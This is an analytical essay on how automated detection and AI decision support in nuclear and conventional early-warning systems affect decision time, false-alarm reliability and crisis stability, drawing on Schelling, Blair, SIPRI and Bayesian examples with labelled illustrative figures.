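# Automation bias, machine-speed interaction and the time left for de-escalation between armed rivals

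## The warning, the decision and the argument in outline

Deterrence is the effort to prevent an attack by convincing a rival that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. Nuclear-armed states rely mainly on the threat of retaliation, while other states use conventional missiles, air defences and allies. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival believes that enough of the defender's forces would survive a first strike to retaliate, an ability that strategists call a second-strike capability. The rival must also believe that it is safe to hold back, because a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does has little to lose by attacking first.

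Many parts of the nuclear weapons infrastructure have run automatically since the 1960s, as Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. All nine nuclear-armed states are now modernising their arsenals. They are also investing in military AI to speed up decisions and give weapons more autonomy, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). One worry is that a machine could launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Another is that automated detection and response could take away the time to doubt a warning, contact the other side and wait, which is partly how rivals avoid unwanted wars. This could happen even where a person still gives every order.

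### The fear of striking too late

Two governments that both prefer peace might still frighten each other into war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied whether a small initial chance of attack can grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side allows for the other's fears. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that a frightened government has to weigh the harm of a war it starts, the greater harm of a war it fails to start in time, and the likelihood that war will come anyway.

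Let F be the harm the government suffers in a war it starts, S the harm it suffers in a war the rival starts, and p the probability that the rival will attack if the government waits. If peace counts as zero harm, striking first brings harm F and waiting brings p × S on average, so striking looks less harmful once p is greater than F/S. Suppose S is 100 (the figures here are invented, in any unit of harm) and the government puts the chance of attack at 70 per cent. It will strike if F is 60 but wait if F is 95.

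Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, however much it fears the other is about to strike. In the terms above, F is at least as large as S for both sides. Actual rivals vary in how close they come to this condition. The definition in *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* also covers incentives to escalate a confrontation, which makes it easier to apply to conventional rivals.

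Time affects both halves of the comparison. A government whose forces would survive an attack loses little by waiting, so S stays close to F, and while it waits it can gather evidence about whether the attack is real. Schelling saw that a rival that knows this has less reason to expect a hasty attack, and so less reason to launch one itself. He also insisted that "accidents do not cause war", because somebody has to decide to start one. A radar fault is dangerous insofar as it leads to such a decision, so he wanted governments to constrain decisions as well as prevent faults.

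States can also move towards war without a calculation of this sort. Inadvertent escalation occurs when people make a conflict more severe through acts that they did not intend or expect to have that effect. SIPRI distinguishes it from deliberate escalation, which a state intends, and from accidental escalation, which follows from mistaken or unauthorised acts. Inadvertent and accidental escalation overlap when, for instance, an officer deliberately fires at an aircraft that software has wrongly labelled hostile.

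Conventional forces matter here because they share equipment with nuclear ones. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to watch for nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A rival might launch a cyberattack on these satellites for a conventional purpose, and Washington might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

### One warning, from sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems in the American network. This network is convenient to follow because Congress has published a good deal about how it handles a warning.

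The warning begins when infrared satellites detect heat from the plume of a burning rocket motor. Staff and their computers then classify the plume by comparing its signature with those of missiles seen before. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground produce similar signatures, so a system sensitive enough to miss no launch will also pick up many things that are not threatening launches.

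The staff next assess the warning. A ground radar tracks the object itself, so it provides a check that does not depend on heat. American practice requires such a check under a rule called dual phenomenology, which says that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm an attack warning. Early-warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then have to state their initial confidence that missiles threaten North America. According to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, they can answer none, medium or high, and a warning rated medium or high goes to the President.

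In 1980, a doubtful detection went first to a missile display conference among the command posts. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The President joined only at the third stage, a missile attack conference. Hart and Goldwater's figures show how much the early stages filtered out. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences, and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America. Across 1979 and 1980 there were four threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

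Only the US President can order a nuclear launch, and he needs nobody's agreement. The Congressional Research Service describes an emergency conference in which the Secretary of Defense and senior officers assess the attack for the President and explain his options. He can choose from a book of prepared plans or, if time permits, ask for a new one. To give the order, he proves his identity with codes he carries on a card, and Strategic Command then directs the forces to launch. Other states have different arrangements. In China, according to SIPRI, a collective body may have to authorise nuclear use.

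Decision time is what remains for the person who must decide, after detection, assessment and consultation and before action would come too late. It can be written as a subtraction:

decision time = total warning time − time to detect, assess and consult − time to carry out the order

Some analysts estimate that a missile attack on the United States would leave less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. This limit matters most to a state that practises launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The crew of an air-defence battery or a warship goes through the same steps in much less time. Radar detects an object, software classifies it, and a small crew assesses the threat and fires, sometimes within seconds and without involving a head of government.

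### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts unless they stop it. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires only when they are on the loop.

American nuclear policy uses the stricter arrangement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision on nuclear use. Congress added, in a policy statement for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, accepted the same limit, but the Congressional Research Service reports that he also said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making".

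That last phrase describes a decision-support system, which is software that sorts data, classifies objects or recommends actions to a person who decides. The person keeps formal authority, but the software can still weaken their control over the decision. SIPRI sees the main danger in people losing the conditions they need to exercise judgment, more than in their being removed from the decision.

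Suppose an air-defence officer must approve every shot. Her screen shows an approaching aircraft, the label "hostile" and a recommendation to fire, and she has twenty seconds to decide. The label, the speed and the predicted path all come from the same software. She could check them by calling another radar station, but the call takes two minutes. The rules let her refuse, so she is in the loop by any definition, but she has no evidence on which to refuse and no time to get any. A second display with data from a separate radar might help her more than another twenty seconds, which she would spend looking at the same screen.

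Some officers in the American warning network of 1980 had that kind of second display. Satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to NORAD and three other command posts. Those three also received NORAD's processed version, so their duty officers could compare the two. All the other sensors sent their data only to NORAD, and the other posts saw only its conclusions.

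### The argument in five premises

The case against automating detection and response rests on five premises, and each of them could be false while the others are true.

1. **Decision time is short, and the minutes that automation saves may not go to the person who decides.** Faster detection lengthens decision time only if nothing else uses up the gain. Commanders may spend it on firing sooner. Horowitz notes that armed forces want AI partly in order to operate at "machine speed" and act before an opponent can, and that governments fearing rapid defeat might adopt launch on warning or hand launch authority to lower commanders in advance.

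2. **Automated warnings can be wrong or forged.** Nobody has a large collection of real nuclear attacks from which a program could learn, so developers would have to train it on simulations. The result may be brittle, working well in the conditions its developers expected and failing abruptly outside them. An enemy or a third party may also try spoofing, that is, feeding a sensor or classifier false signals so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is.

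3. **People under pressure may fail to catch the error.** One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Another has nothing to do with misplaced trust. SIPRI observes that even users who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to check its output when the data are complex and the deadline is close. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that the workings of neural networks, which learn patterns from data, are hard to explain, so operators may lack the information to challenge a wrong answer as well as the time.

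4. **Opposed automated systems can drive each other on.** One side's automatic response becomes the other side's next warning. In a flash war, the proposed scenario that takes its name from the stock market's flash crash, a clash escalates in this way before people can intervene. Neither system has to malfunction for this to happen. Each may do exactly what its owners built it to do.

5. **Deterrence depends on a chance to pause and read signals.** In a crisis governments make threats, move forces and raise or lower alert levels while their diplomats talk, and each move is partly a message. Somebody has to work out what the message means. Predictive software does well with the path of a ballistic missile, but SIPRI doubts that it can infer intentions or resolve from what a rival does. After an accident, too, a government may need time to tell its rival what happened and ask it, in Schelling's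 words, "to sit still until the dust settles".

This list contains two routes to an unwanted war. In the first, a hurried person believes a false warning. In the second, each side reacts to something the other really did, so war can start without a false warning. A remedy for the first, such as an independent sensor, may do nothing to prevent the second.

Both routes become much less dangerous if leaders can wait. Even if every officer in the chain believes a false alarm, a President with submarines safely at sea could still hold back and look for more evidence. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether leaders believe they must act at once, which depends on their forces and war plans at least as much as on their software.

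### The case that automation gives leaders time

The opposing thesis is that better and faster information gives leaders more time and fewer false alarms. It rests on the same subtraction, because if a machine shortens detection and assessment, more time is left for the decision. Messmer has doubts, but accepts that AI can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more comprehensively than people can, and that in early warning this could give leaders longer to decide and de-escalate. Horowitz suggests that recognising a launch more quickly could "buy back time" for deliberate thought and so reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning.

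The thesis has some official support. Congress ordered a study of how to give the President more time to decide, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, listed better warning sensors and clearer displays of critical information among the options. They argued that the earlier staff identify a threat, the longer they have to prepare options and consult. They valued extra time only as a means to a better decision, since a President with more time can still go wrong through bad assumptions, groupthink or too much information. The study also recommended forces that could survive an attack and advisers who had practised their part.

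Defenders of automation also question whether soldiers hand their judgment to machines. People who are tired, angry or badly trained make lethal mistakes too, and software might prevent some of those mistakes. Horowitz adds that armed forces test their systems strictly and that leaders dislike limiting their own choices over nuclear use, so both have reason to keep control. Hart and Goldwater took a similar view of the computers of 1980. They wrote that the United States could not do without the computers, but that trained people judged the data at every step and only those people could order a response.

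Much of this disagreement concerns choices governments have not yet made, and Horowitz concedes that AI in nuclear forces is too new for an empirical verdict. His own prediction, which fits Schelling's comparison, depends on how secure a state considers its second-strike capability. States confident of that capability have little reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed. Those that feel vulnerable may find automation more tempting, and he names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples.

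## How much time leaders have, and what automation does to it

The first premise of the case against automation concerns how many minutes leaders have, and analysts have published enough figures to check it roughly. The check uses the subtraction given earlier, with the missile's flight time as the total warning time.

### Three flight times

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American sequence minute by minute for a missile fired from Russia. An infrared satellite detects the plume one minute after launch, and the early-warning teams report their confidence at minute 4. Reaching the President and getting advisers on the line takes up to five more minutes. The head of Strategic Command briefs the President between minutes 9 and 10, and the President then has until minute 17 to decide. The Pentagon needs about three minutes to check the President's identity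 and to format and transmit the order. Launch crews need two more minutes to authenticate it and unlock the missiles, which then leave their silos over five minutes. The last missile leaves at minute 27, when the first Russian warheads could begin to land.

27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes

If the first warheads arrive at minute 30 instead, he has ten minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites a similar estimate of less than ten minutes.

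Other published figures seem to contradict this one, mostly because they count different things. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the President two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows 18 to 28 minutes for everything except the launch process, which takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. The two minutes for land-based missiles seem to cover only the crews' step in Blair's sequence, not the transmission of the order or the five-minute salvo.

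A detail in Blair's timeline helps explain Lewis's low figure. The ground radars, which supply the independent check that dual phenomenology requires, detect the missiles only between minute ten and minute fifteen, so the President begins to deliberate with satellite data alone. If the radars report at minute fifteen, he has two minutes left to deliberate with data from both kinds of sensor.

A missile from a submarine near the coast may leave no time at all. American staff need ten minutes before the President can begin deciding, and another five pass between his decision and the first silo launch, so a warhead that lands within fifteen minutes arrives before the procedure could end. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that a submarine missile fired on an unusually low, flat path would reach its target in about the time it takes to launch a land-based missile.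 In a declassified 1975 report published by the National Security Archive (2019), RAND analysts put that launch at about seven minutes, from the President's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. To get the missiles away in time, the President would have to decide at the moment the enemy fired.

That is close to the worst case, and silos may not be the target. Gronlund and Wright found that submarine missiles on flat paths could attack bomber bases up to about 2,000 kilometres away, but would need manoeuvring warheads to attack hardened targets such as silos. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) suggested that the Soviet Union might instead move a few submarines closer to the United States and fire on normal trajectories, which would shorten the flight by less. Cruise missiles could be worse for the defender. Blair expected stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched from submarines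 off the American coast to reach their targets undetected.

*Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculated that a missile could fly between India and Pakistan in as little as 300 seconds. An American President's briefing would not yet have begun by then. Scientific American reports that a radar such as the one India imported from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch. That leaves 190 seconds to check the warning, reach a leader, decide, send the order and fire. American scientists once spent eight minutes establishing that one warning was false. Mian and colleagues concluded that there would at best be enough time to confirm the signal, so any response before impact would have to be automatic and decided in advance.

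Cruise missiles leave Pakistan's leaders less time to react than India's. The 2026 article *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* gives flight times of two to five minutes for India's supersonic BrahMos to reach Pakistan and ten to fifteen minutes for Pakistan's slower cruise missiles to reach India.

### Launch on warning

A government faces these deadlines only if it wants to fire before the warheads land. According to Blair (2020) in *Loose Cannons*, launch on warning needs early detection, a quick presidential decision and rapid action by the crews. A delay in any of these can make it fail. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minute 35 at the earliest, after the first Russian warheads have landed. The pressure to launch quickly comes from the missiles in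 silos, because the attacker knows where they are.

Silo missiles once had advantages that seemed to justify giving leaders so little time to decide. In the 1960s they were more accurate than submarine missiles, and the Pentagon could not communicate reliably with submarines at sea, according to *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (Wright, Hartung and Gronlund, 2020). Then Soviet missiles became accurate enough to destroy silos, and in the early 1970s the Air Force put its silo missiles on constant high alert so that it could launch them within minutes. A 1968 official history of Strategic Air Command, also at the National Security Archive, had already described firing on warning as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos.

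Wright and colleagues consider the original reasons obsolete, because submarine missiles are now at least as accurate as silo missiles and the Navy can communicate securely with its submarines. In 2020 the United States still kept 400 silo missiles on high alert. Supporters of the silos reply that an attacker would have to use many warheads to attack them, and that the silo missiles would be a reserve if somebody learned to track submarines. Wright and colleagues think missiles off alert could serve both purposes.

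People disagree about whether the United States would launch on warning. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a standing ability to launch promptly if the President authorises it. Critics allege that launch on warning is, in practice, the policy of both Washington and Moscow. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) presents that charge alongside the reply that the ability to launch promptly helps to deter an attack. The disagreement hardly affects how much time a President has, because keeping the option open requires a decision by the deadline.

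### When launching beats waiting

Suppose the deadline has come and the President must either launch the silo missiles or risk losing them. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If he launches on a false alarm, he starts a nuclear war, which does harm C. If he waits and the attack is real, waiting does extra harm L. L covers what a launch would have saved, such as the silo missiles and perhaps the ability to give an order at all, but not the destruction that the incoming warheads would cause either way.

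Launching costs (1 − p) × C on average, and waiting costs p × L. Launching is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

Schelling's comparison concerned an attack that might still come, but here the attack may already be under way. If C is 100 and L is 10, figures invented for illustration, the threshold is 100/110, so the President should be more than 91 per cent sure before he launches. If his submarines are so safe that L is only 2, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. If nearly all his weapons are exposed and L is also 100, it falls to 50 per cent. A one-in-ten chance of a real attack would justify launching only if L were at least nine times C.

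The formula is useful for comparing remedies, even though no President is likely to work it out in the seven minutes. Better sensors change p, though how far anyone can trust a machine's warning is a separate problem. Safer forces lower L. Extra time changes neither C nor L, but new evidence could arrive and move p across the threshold. Without new evidence, extra minutes don't affect whether p crosses the threshold, though they may help the President choose a less destructive response.

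The formula also leaves out an argument for keeping the option. Chambers and colleagues wrote that an adversary who knows the United States can launch promptly will find an attack harder to plan, and so is less likely to try one. This benefit, if it exists, comes before any alarm, and the President may never have to use the option. Other purposes on their list belong in L, such as destroying an enemy's weapons before they can be fired, or firing American ones before the President loses contact with them. They expected the President to have hours or days for some of these decisions, in which case faster detection would make little difference.

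### What happens to two and a half minutes

Blair's timeline allows three minutes for the first assessment, from minute one to minute four. If new software did the same work in thirty seconds and nothing else changed, the President's briefing would end at minute 7.5, and his seven minutes would become nine and a half, an increase of more than a third. The table compares this case with three ways the gain could be lost. Only the first row follows Blair, and the rest are illustrative.

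| Minutes | Launch to impact | Detection | Assessment | Contact and briefing | Carrying out the order | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair's sequence | 27 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Faster software only | 27 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Faster software, faster missile | 24.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Faster software, later detection | 27 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Faster software, with 2.5 minutes to check its output | 27 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

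In the second row, the President gains his extra time at the start, when he has only the satellite data. Software cannot bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner, so the radar report still arrives between minute ten and minute fifteen. The President can use the extra time to consult or to ask for more options, but he will learn little more about whether the attack is real unless the software also extracts more information from the satellite data.

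In South Asia, if Indian staff needed three minutes on top of the radar's 110 seconds, ten seconds of the flight would remain. The same saving from faster software would raise that to 160 seconds. The decision, the order and the launch would all have to fit into that time, and in the American sequence the order and the first launch alone take five minutes.

A rival can cancel the time gained from automation by shortening its missiles' flight. Wright and Tracy (2023) show in *Hypersonic Weapons* that a ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead on a flat trajectory can arrive sooner than a hypersonic glider, although much of the discussion of faster weapons concerns gliders. Gliders travel long distances inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, but air drag slows them. Engineers have tested manoeuvring warheads since the 1980s, so a rival would not need a new kind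 of weapon to cancel the two and a half minutes gained from better software. It could also shorten the flight by moving a submarine closer to the target.

Late detection can take away far more decision time than slow assessment. *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (Postol, 2017) reported that Russia had no working infrared warning satellites and relied on ground radars, which cannot see over the horizon. It estimated that Russia would have fifteen minutes of warning or less, against about thirty for the United States. In the American sequence, the steps between detection and the last silo launch take nineteen minutes even if the President decides instantly. A Russian leader whose staff worked at that pace would have no time to deliberate. Software that reads the radar data faster would help him, but much less than a satellite that could detect the launch.

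The last row of the table comes from *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), which argues that the time gained by using AI may be an illusion. A program with an excellent average record can still be wrong about a particular alarm, and it may make mistakes that no person would make. Because of what a false alarm could lead to, somebody has to check the output, and the check may take as many minutes as the program saved, or more. The paper supports this with reasoning and gives no timings from a real warning centre. How strong the argument is depends on what the check involves. Comparing the output with a radar report that is coming anyway adds no time, but working out why a neural network produced that output could take longer than the missile's flight.

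Leaders can also lose the time saved by expecting everyone to act sooner. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) summarises a workshop where some participants feared that AI analysis would itself encourage quicker decisions and so raise the tempo of a conflict. In the table's terms, the deadline for an answer would move from minute seventeen to minute fourteen and a half only because the briefing ends earlier.

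Amoroso and colleagues give Gaza as an example of this pressure. According to anonymous sources in the magazines +972 and Local Call, Israeli software raised the output of potential targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. The sources said that the staff who reviewed the targets felt judged by how many they approved, and one reported spending about twenty seconds on each. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), citing later reporting in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge that early accounts of operators having only seconds were probably incorrect, and that what mattered was the level of confidence that commanders accepted. It is plausible either way that superiors pressed staff to match the software's pace, but the evidence for it here is anonymous testimony.

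### The case that AI lengthens decision time

The table probably understates the benefit that defenders of AI expect, because it assumes that AI only speeds up one existing step. Software might also spare commanders some alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a machine-learning program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. She also suggests that a program could look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. This might be especially valuable, since technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, and an officer who learns early that a sensor has failed can end the alarm before her superiors have to respond.

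The biggest gains may come before any launch. Chambers and colleagues wanted better warning of an adversary's preparations, and one hour of it would outweigh every number in the table. Rhombus Power, which sells predictive software to the US Air Force, claims to have done something like this. Its officials told Politico that they had helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* repeats this vendor's account of its own product, and also reports that about 25,000 of the roughly 32,000 predictions the company's system made in 2023 were accurate. A wrong prediction that a rival is preparing its missiles could leave leaders less time, if it prompted an alert that the rival then had to interpret.

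Horowitz suggested that faster detection could give leaders time to think, but also describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* how that benefit could disappear. After early disappointments with a technology, soldiers may trust it too little, even after it has become good. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when it is right, or more reliable than one's own judgment. Officers who repeated the software's work by hand would use up the minutes it had saved.

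The case for using automation to give leaders more time depends on conditions that better software cannot guarantee. The minutes saved must go to the person who decides, so the procedure must keep the same deadline when the assessment comes sooner. Staff need a quick way to check the output against an independent source. The rival must not respond by cutting missile flight time, and the leader's forces must be safe enough that the leader can use the extra minutes to question the assessment. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also pointed out that governments can create decision time in other ways, some of them perhaps less risky than AI. They knew of no agreed American method for comparing the alternatives.

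### What militaries have automated so far

American officials have said more about principles, such as keeping a human in the loop, than about machines. The Space Force describes its early-warning radars publicly, and Agahi calls the present technology semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. In September 2026 Defense News reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit planned to develop software that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The report does not show that such software is already in the warning network.

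The workshop brought together thirty experts in February 2025, some with government jobs, though they did not speak for the government. They broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of older, rule-based AI that merges data from several command centres. The United States was probably exploring machine learning as well. Public sources did not show whether it used generative AI, which produces text and images, anywhere in NC3. Much of the network was too old to run modern AI.

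In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some nuclear work continued, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Drawing on government documents, contracts and commanders' remarks, The New Republic reaches the more alarming conclusion that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. A contract shows that the Air Force is buying predictive software, but not who will use it in a nuclear crisis. Scharre and Depp's account gives some reason to doubt that AI is moving into the nuclear arsenal quickly.

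Automation has gone further in conventional targeting. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran, and that information reached senior commanders for decision in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days.

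The United States' use of Maven and similar tools against Iran is the clearest case of automation saving time in war, and at least some of that time seems to have gone into a higher rate of attack. Kahn and colleagues call these tools a key part of how the United States hit thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Knowing how long commanders spent on each target would be more informative than knowing how many they hit. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of acting on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the underlying intelligence.

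Maven is at most indirect evidence about the nuclear case, because an attacker can usually choose when to strike and faces no deadline from an incoming warhead. In principle, the same software could have given each commander hours to reconsider. The side under attack cannot choose the timing, and a faster campaign may leave it less time to negotiate before it loses forces it cannot replace.

### Finding the other side's missiles

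AI could also shorten decision time by helping one side find the other's missiles, even if neither side's warning system changes. A government that expects to lose its mobile launchers or submarines in a first strike has more to lose by waiting, which raises L in the formula. With the invented figures used above, a rise in L from 10 to 100 would lower the certainty needed for a launch from 91 per cent to 50. Schelling's comparison supports the same conclusion. A government that fears losing its forces may even consider striking before it has any warning.

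Horowitz describes how drones might watch mobile launchers while algorithms combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers in near-real time. At sea, sensors at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report submarines as they passed through. The New Republic quotes Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, as writing that continuous AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces would be "especially destabilizing".

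American doctrine gives rivals some reason to worry about what the tracking is for. "Left of launch" is the Pentagon's term for stopping an enemy's missiles before they fly, and The New Republic traces its first public use to a 2014 memo between the chiefs of the Army and Navy. The term now covers cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. A later American review counted such strikes as part of missile defence, but Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the result amounted to a first-strike capability. In a crisis, a government with few missiles would find it hard to tell missile defence of this kind from preparation for a first strike.

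The physical obstacles are large, though. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once, across a country that is trying to hide them, then send their positions to its own weapons and wait for those to arrive. A launcher driving at, say, 40 kilometres an hour moves 20 kilometres during a thirty-minute missile flight. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could do much better against submarines, because the drones have little room for batteries and sensors and communicate poorly under water. Even the narrow passages would require a very large number of sensors. Missing a single submarine could make a first strike disastrous for the attacker.

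A government may fear that its launchers can be tracked even if they can't, and its leaders will act on their own estimate of L. Some may prepare to fire sooner, but they could instead build more missiles or hide them better, which would lower L again without requiring anyone to decide faster. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop noted that AI could also help China predict and track the systems searching for its launchers, and so hide them better. Some experts there suspected that worry about survivability was already behind the growth of China's arsenal.

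## How far a machine's warning can be trusted

Software that saves a President two and a half minutes is useful only if he can trust its warnings. The second premise of the case against automation is that automated warnings can be wrong or forged. A machine's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular alarm is true, because that also depends on the prior probability of an attack, which is how likely one was before the alarm sounded.

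### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. The machine detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. (These figures are invented, like those for the launch decision.) Over ten million ordinary days, there would be about 100 attacks, and the machine would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of some 10,100 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be true.

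Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

Although the machine catches 99 per cent of attacks, an alarm is only about 1 per cent likely to be true. An officer who knows the detection rate might easily mistake it for the chance that an alarm is true.

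Now suppose there is a crisis, and the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100. The same alarm is then about 91 per cent likely to be true, which is the threshold for launching in one of the earlier examples. So a false alarm that staff would rightly dismiss in a quiet month could lead a President to launch in a crisis.

The invented false-alarm rate may make the machine look more reliable than it is. The appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that the United States held either no threat assessment conferences or two in each year from 1977 to 1983. These conferences were the second of the three stages that led to the President. At two a year, or about one every 180 days, an alarm on an ordinary day would be true about 0.2 per cent of the time.

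Better software would have to reduce false alarms a great deal before an alarm on an ordinary day was as likely to be true as false. To reach that point, the machine could give only one false alarm in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. Engineers might build such a machine, but nobody could confirm that rate from its service record. They would have to test it on simulated days and trust that these resembled real ones. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change the chance that an alarm is true.

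Designers also have to trade false alarms against missed attacks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), by Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that describes this trade-off, using a redacted copy the institute obtained. Operators can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but according to the instruction the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". States may prefer different settings. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites a review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike American analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missing an attack.

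Nobody knows the prior probability of a nuclear attack to within a factor of ten. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them. If the chance of attack in the crisis were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the alarm would be true only half the time. Two advisers could therefore agree on how reliable the machine is and still disagree about whether to believe its alarm. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) proposes that analysts revise their estimate as each signal arrives. This would at least require the advisers to state their initial estimates.

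### What a second sensor adds

If a second sensor has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, both will give a false alarm on only one quiet day in a million, while both will detect a real attack about 98 per cent of the time. When both sound the alarm on an ordinary day, the warning is about 91 per cent likely to be true.

The result is very different if a shared fault or a forgery can trigger both sensors at once. If this happens on one day in 10,000, two alarms on an ordinary day have only about a 9 per cent chance of being true. The table gives the probability that the attack is real under each assumption.

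| Chance of attack that day | One alarm | Two alarms, independent errors | Two alarms, shared error on 1 day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

Dual phenomenology uses two different kinds of sensor because sensors of the same kind tend to be fooled by the same things. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, explained that a satellite almost in line with the Sun and the Earth can pick up strong reflections from clouds. If a storm front moved along the edge of the Earth, one thundercloud after another might light up and look like a series of launches. Reflected sunlight caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A radar sends out its own radio pulses and detects their echoes, so sunlight on a cloud would not produce a missile track.

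A second infrared satellite would help with this fault, because a reflection that is bright from one angle is usually faint from another. According to Hayes, American operators could give satellite coverage of a region the top rating only if two satellites could see all of it from different angles. But both satellites would detect a real heat source that resembles a rocket plume, and more infrared readings would not remove the error. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes the general point that somebody has to recognise or anticipate the source of a systematic error before anyone can study and correct for it.

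A simpler error can also occur, which is counting the same report twice. The American network sends each report by a fast route and by a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so software at the receiving end deletes the second copy.

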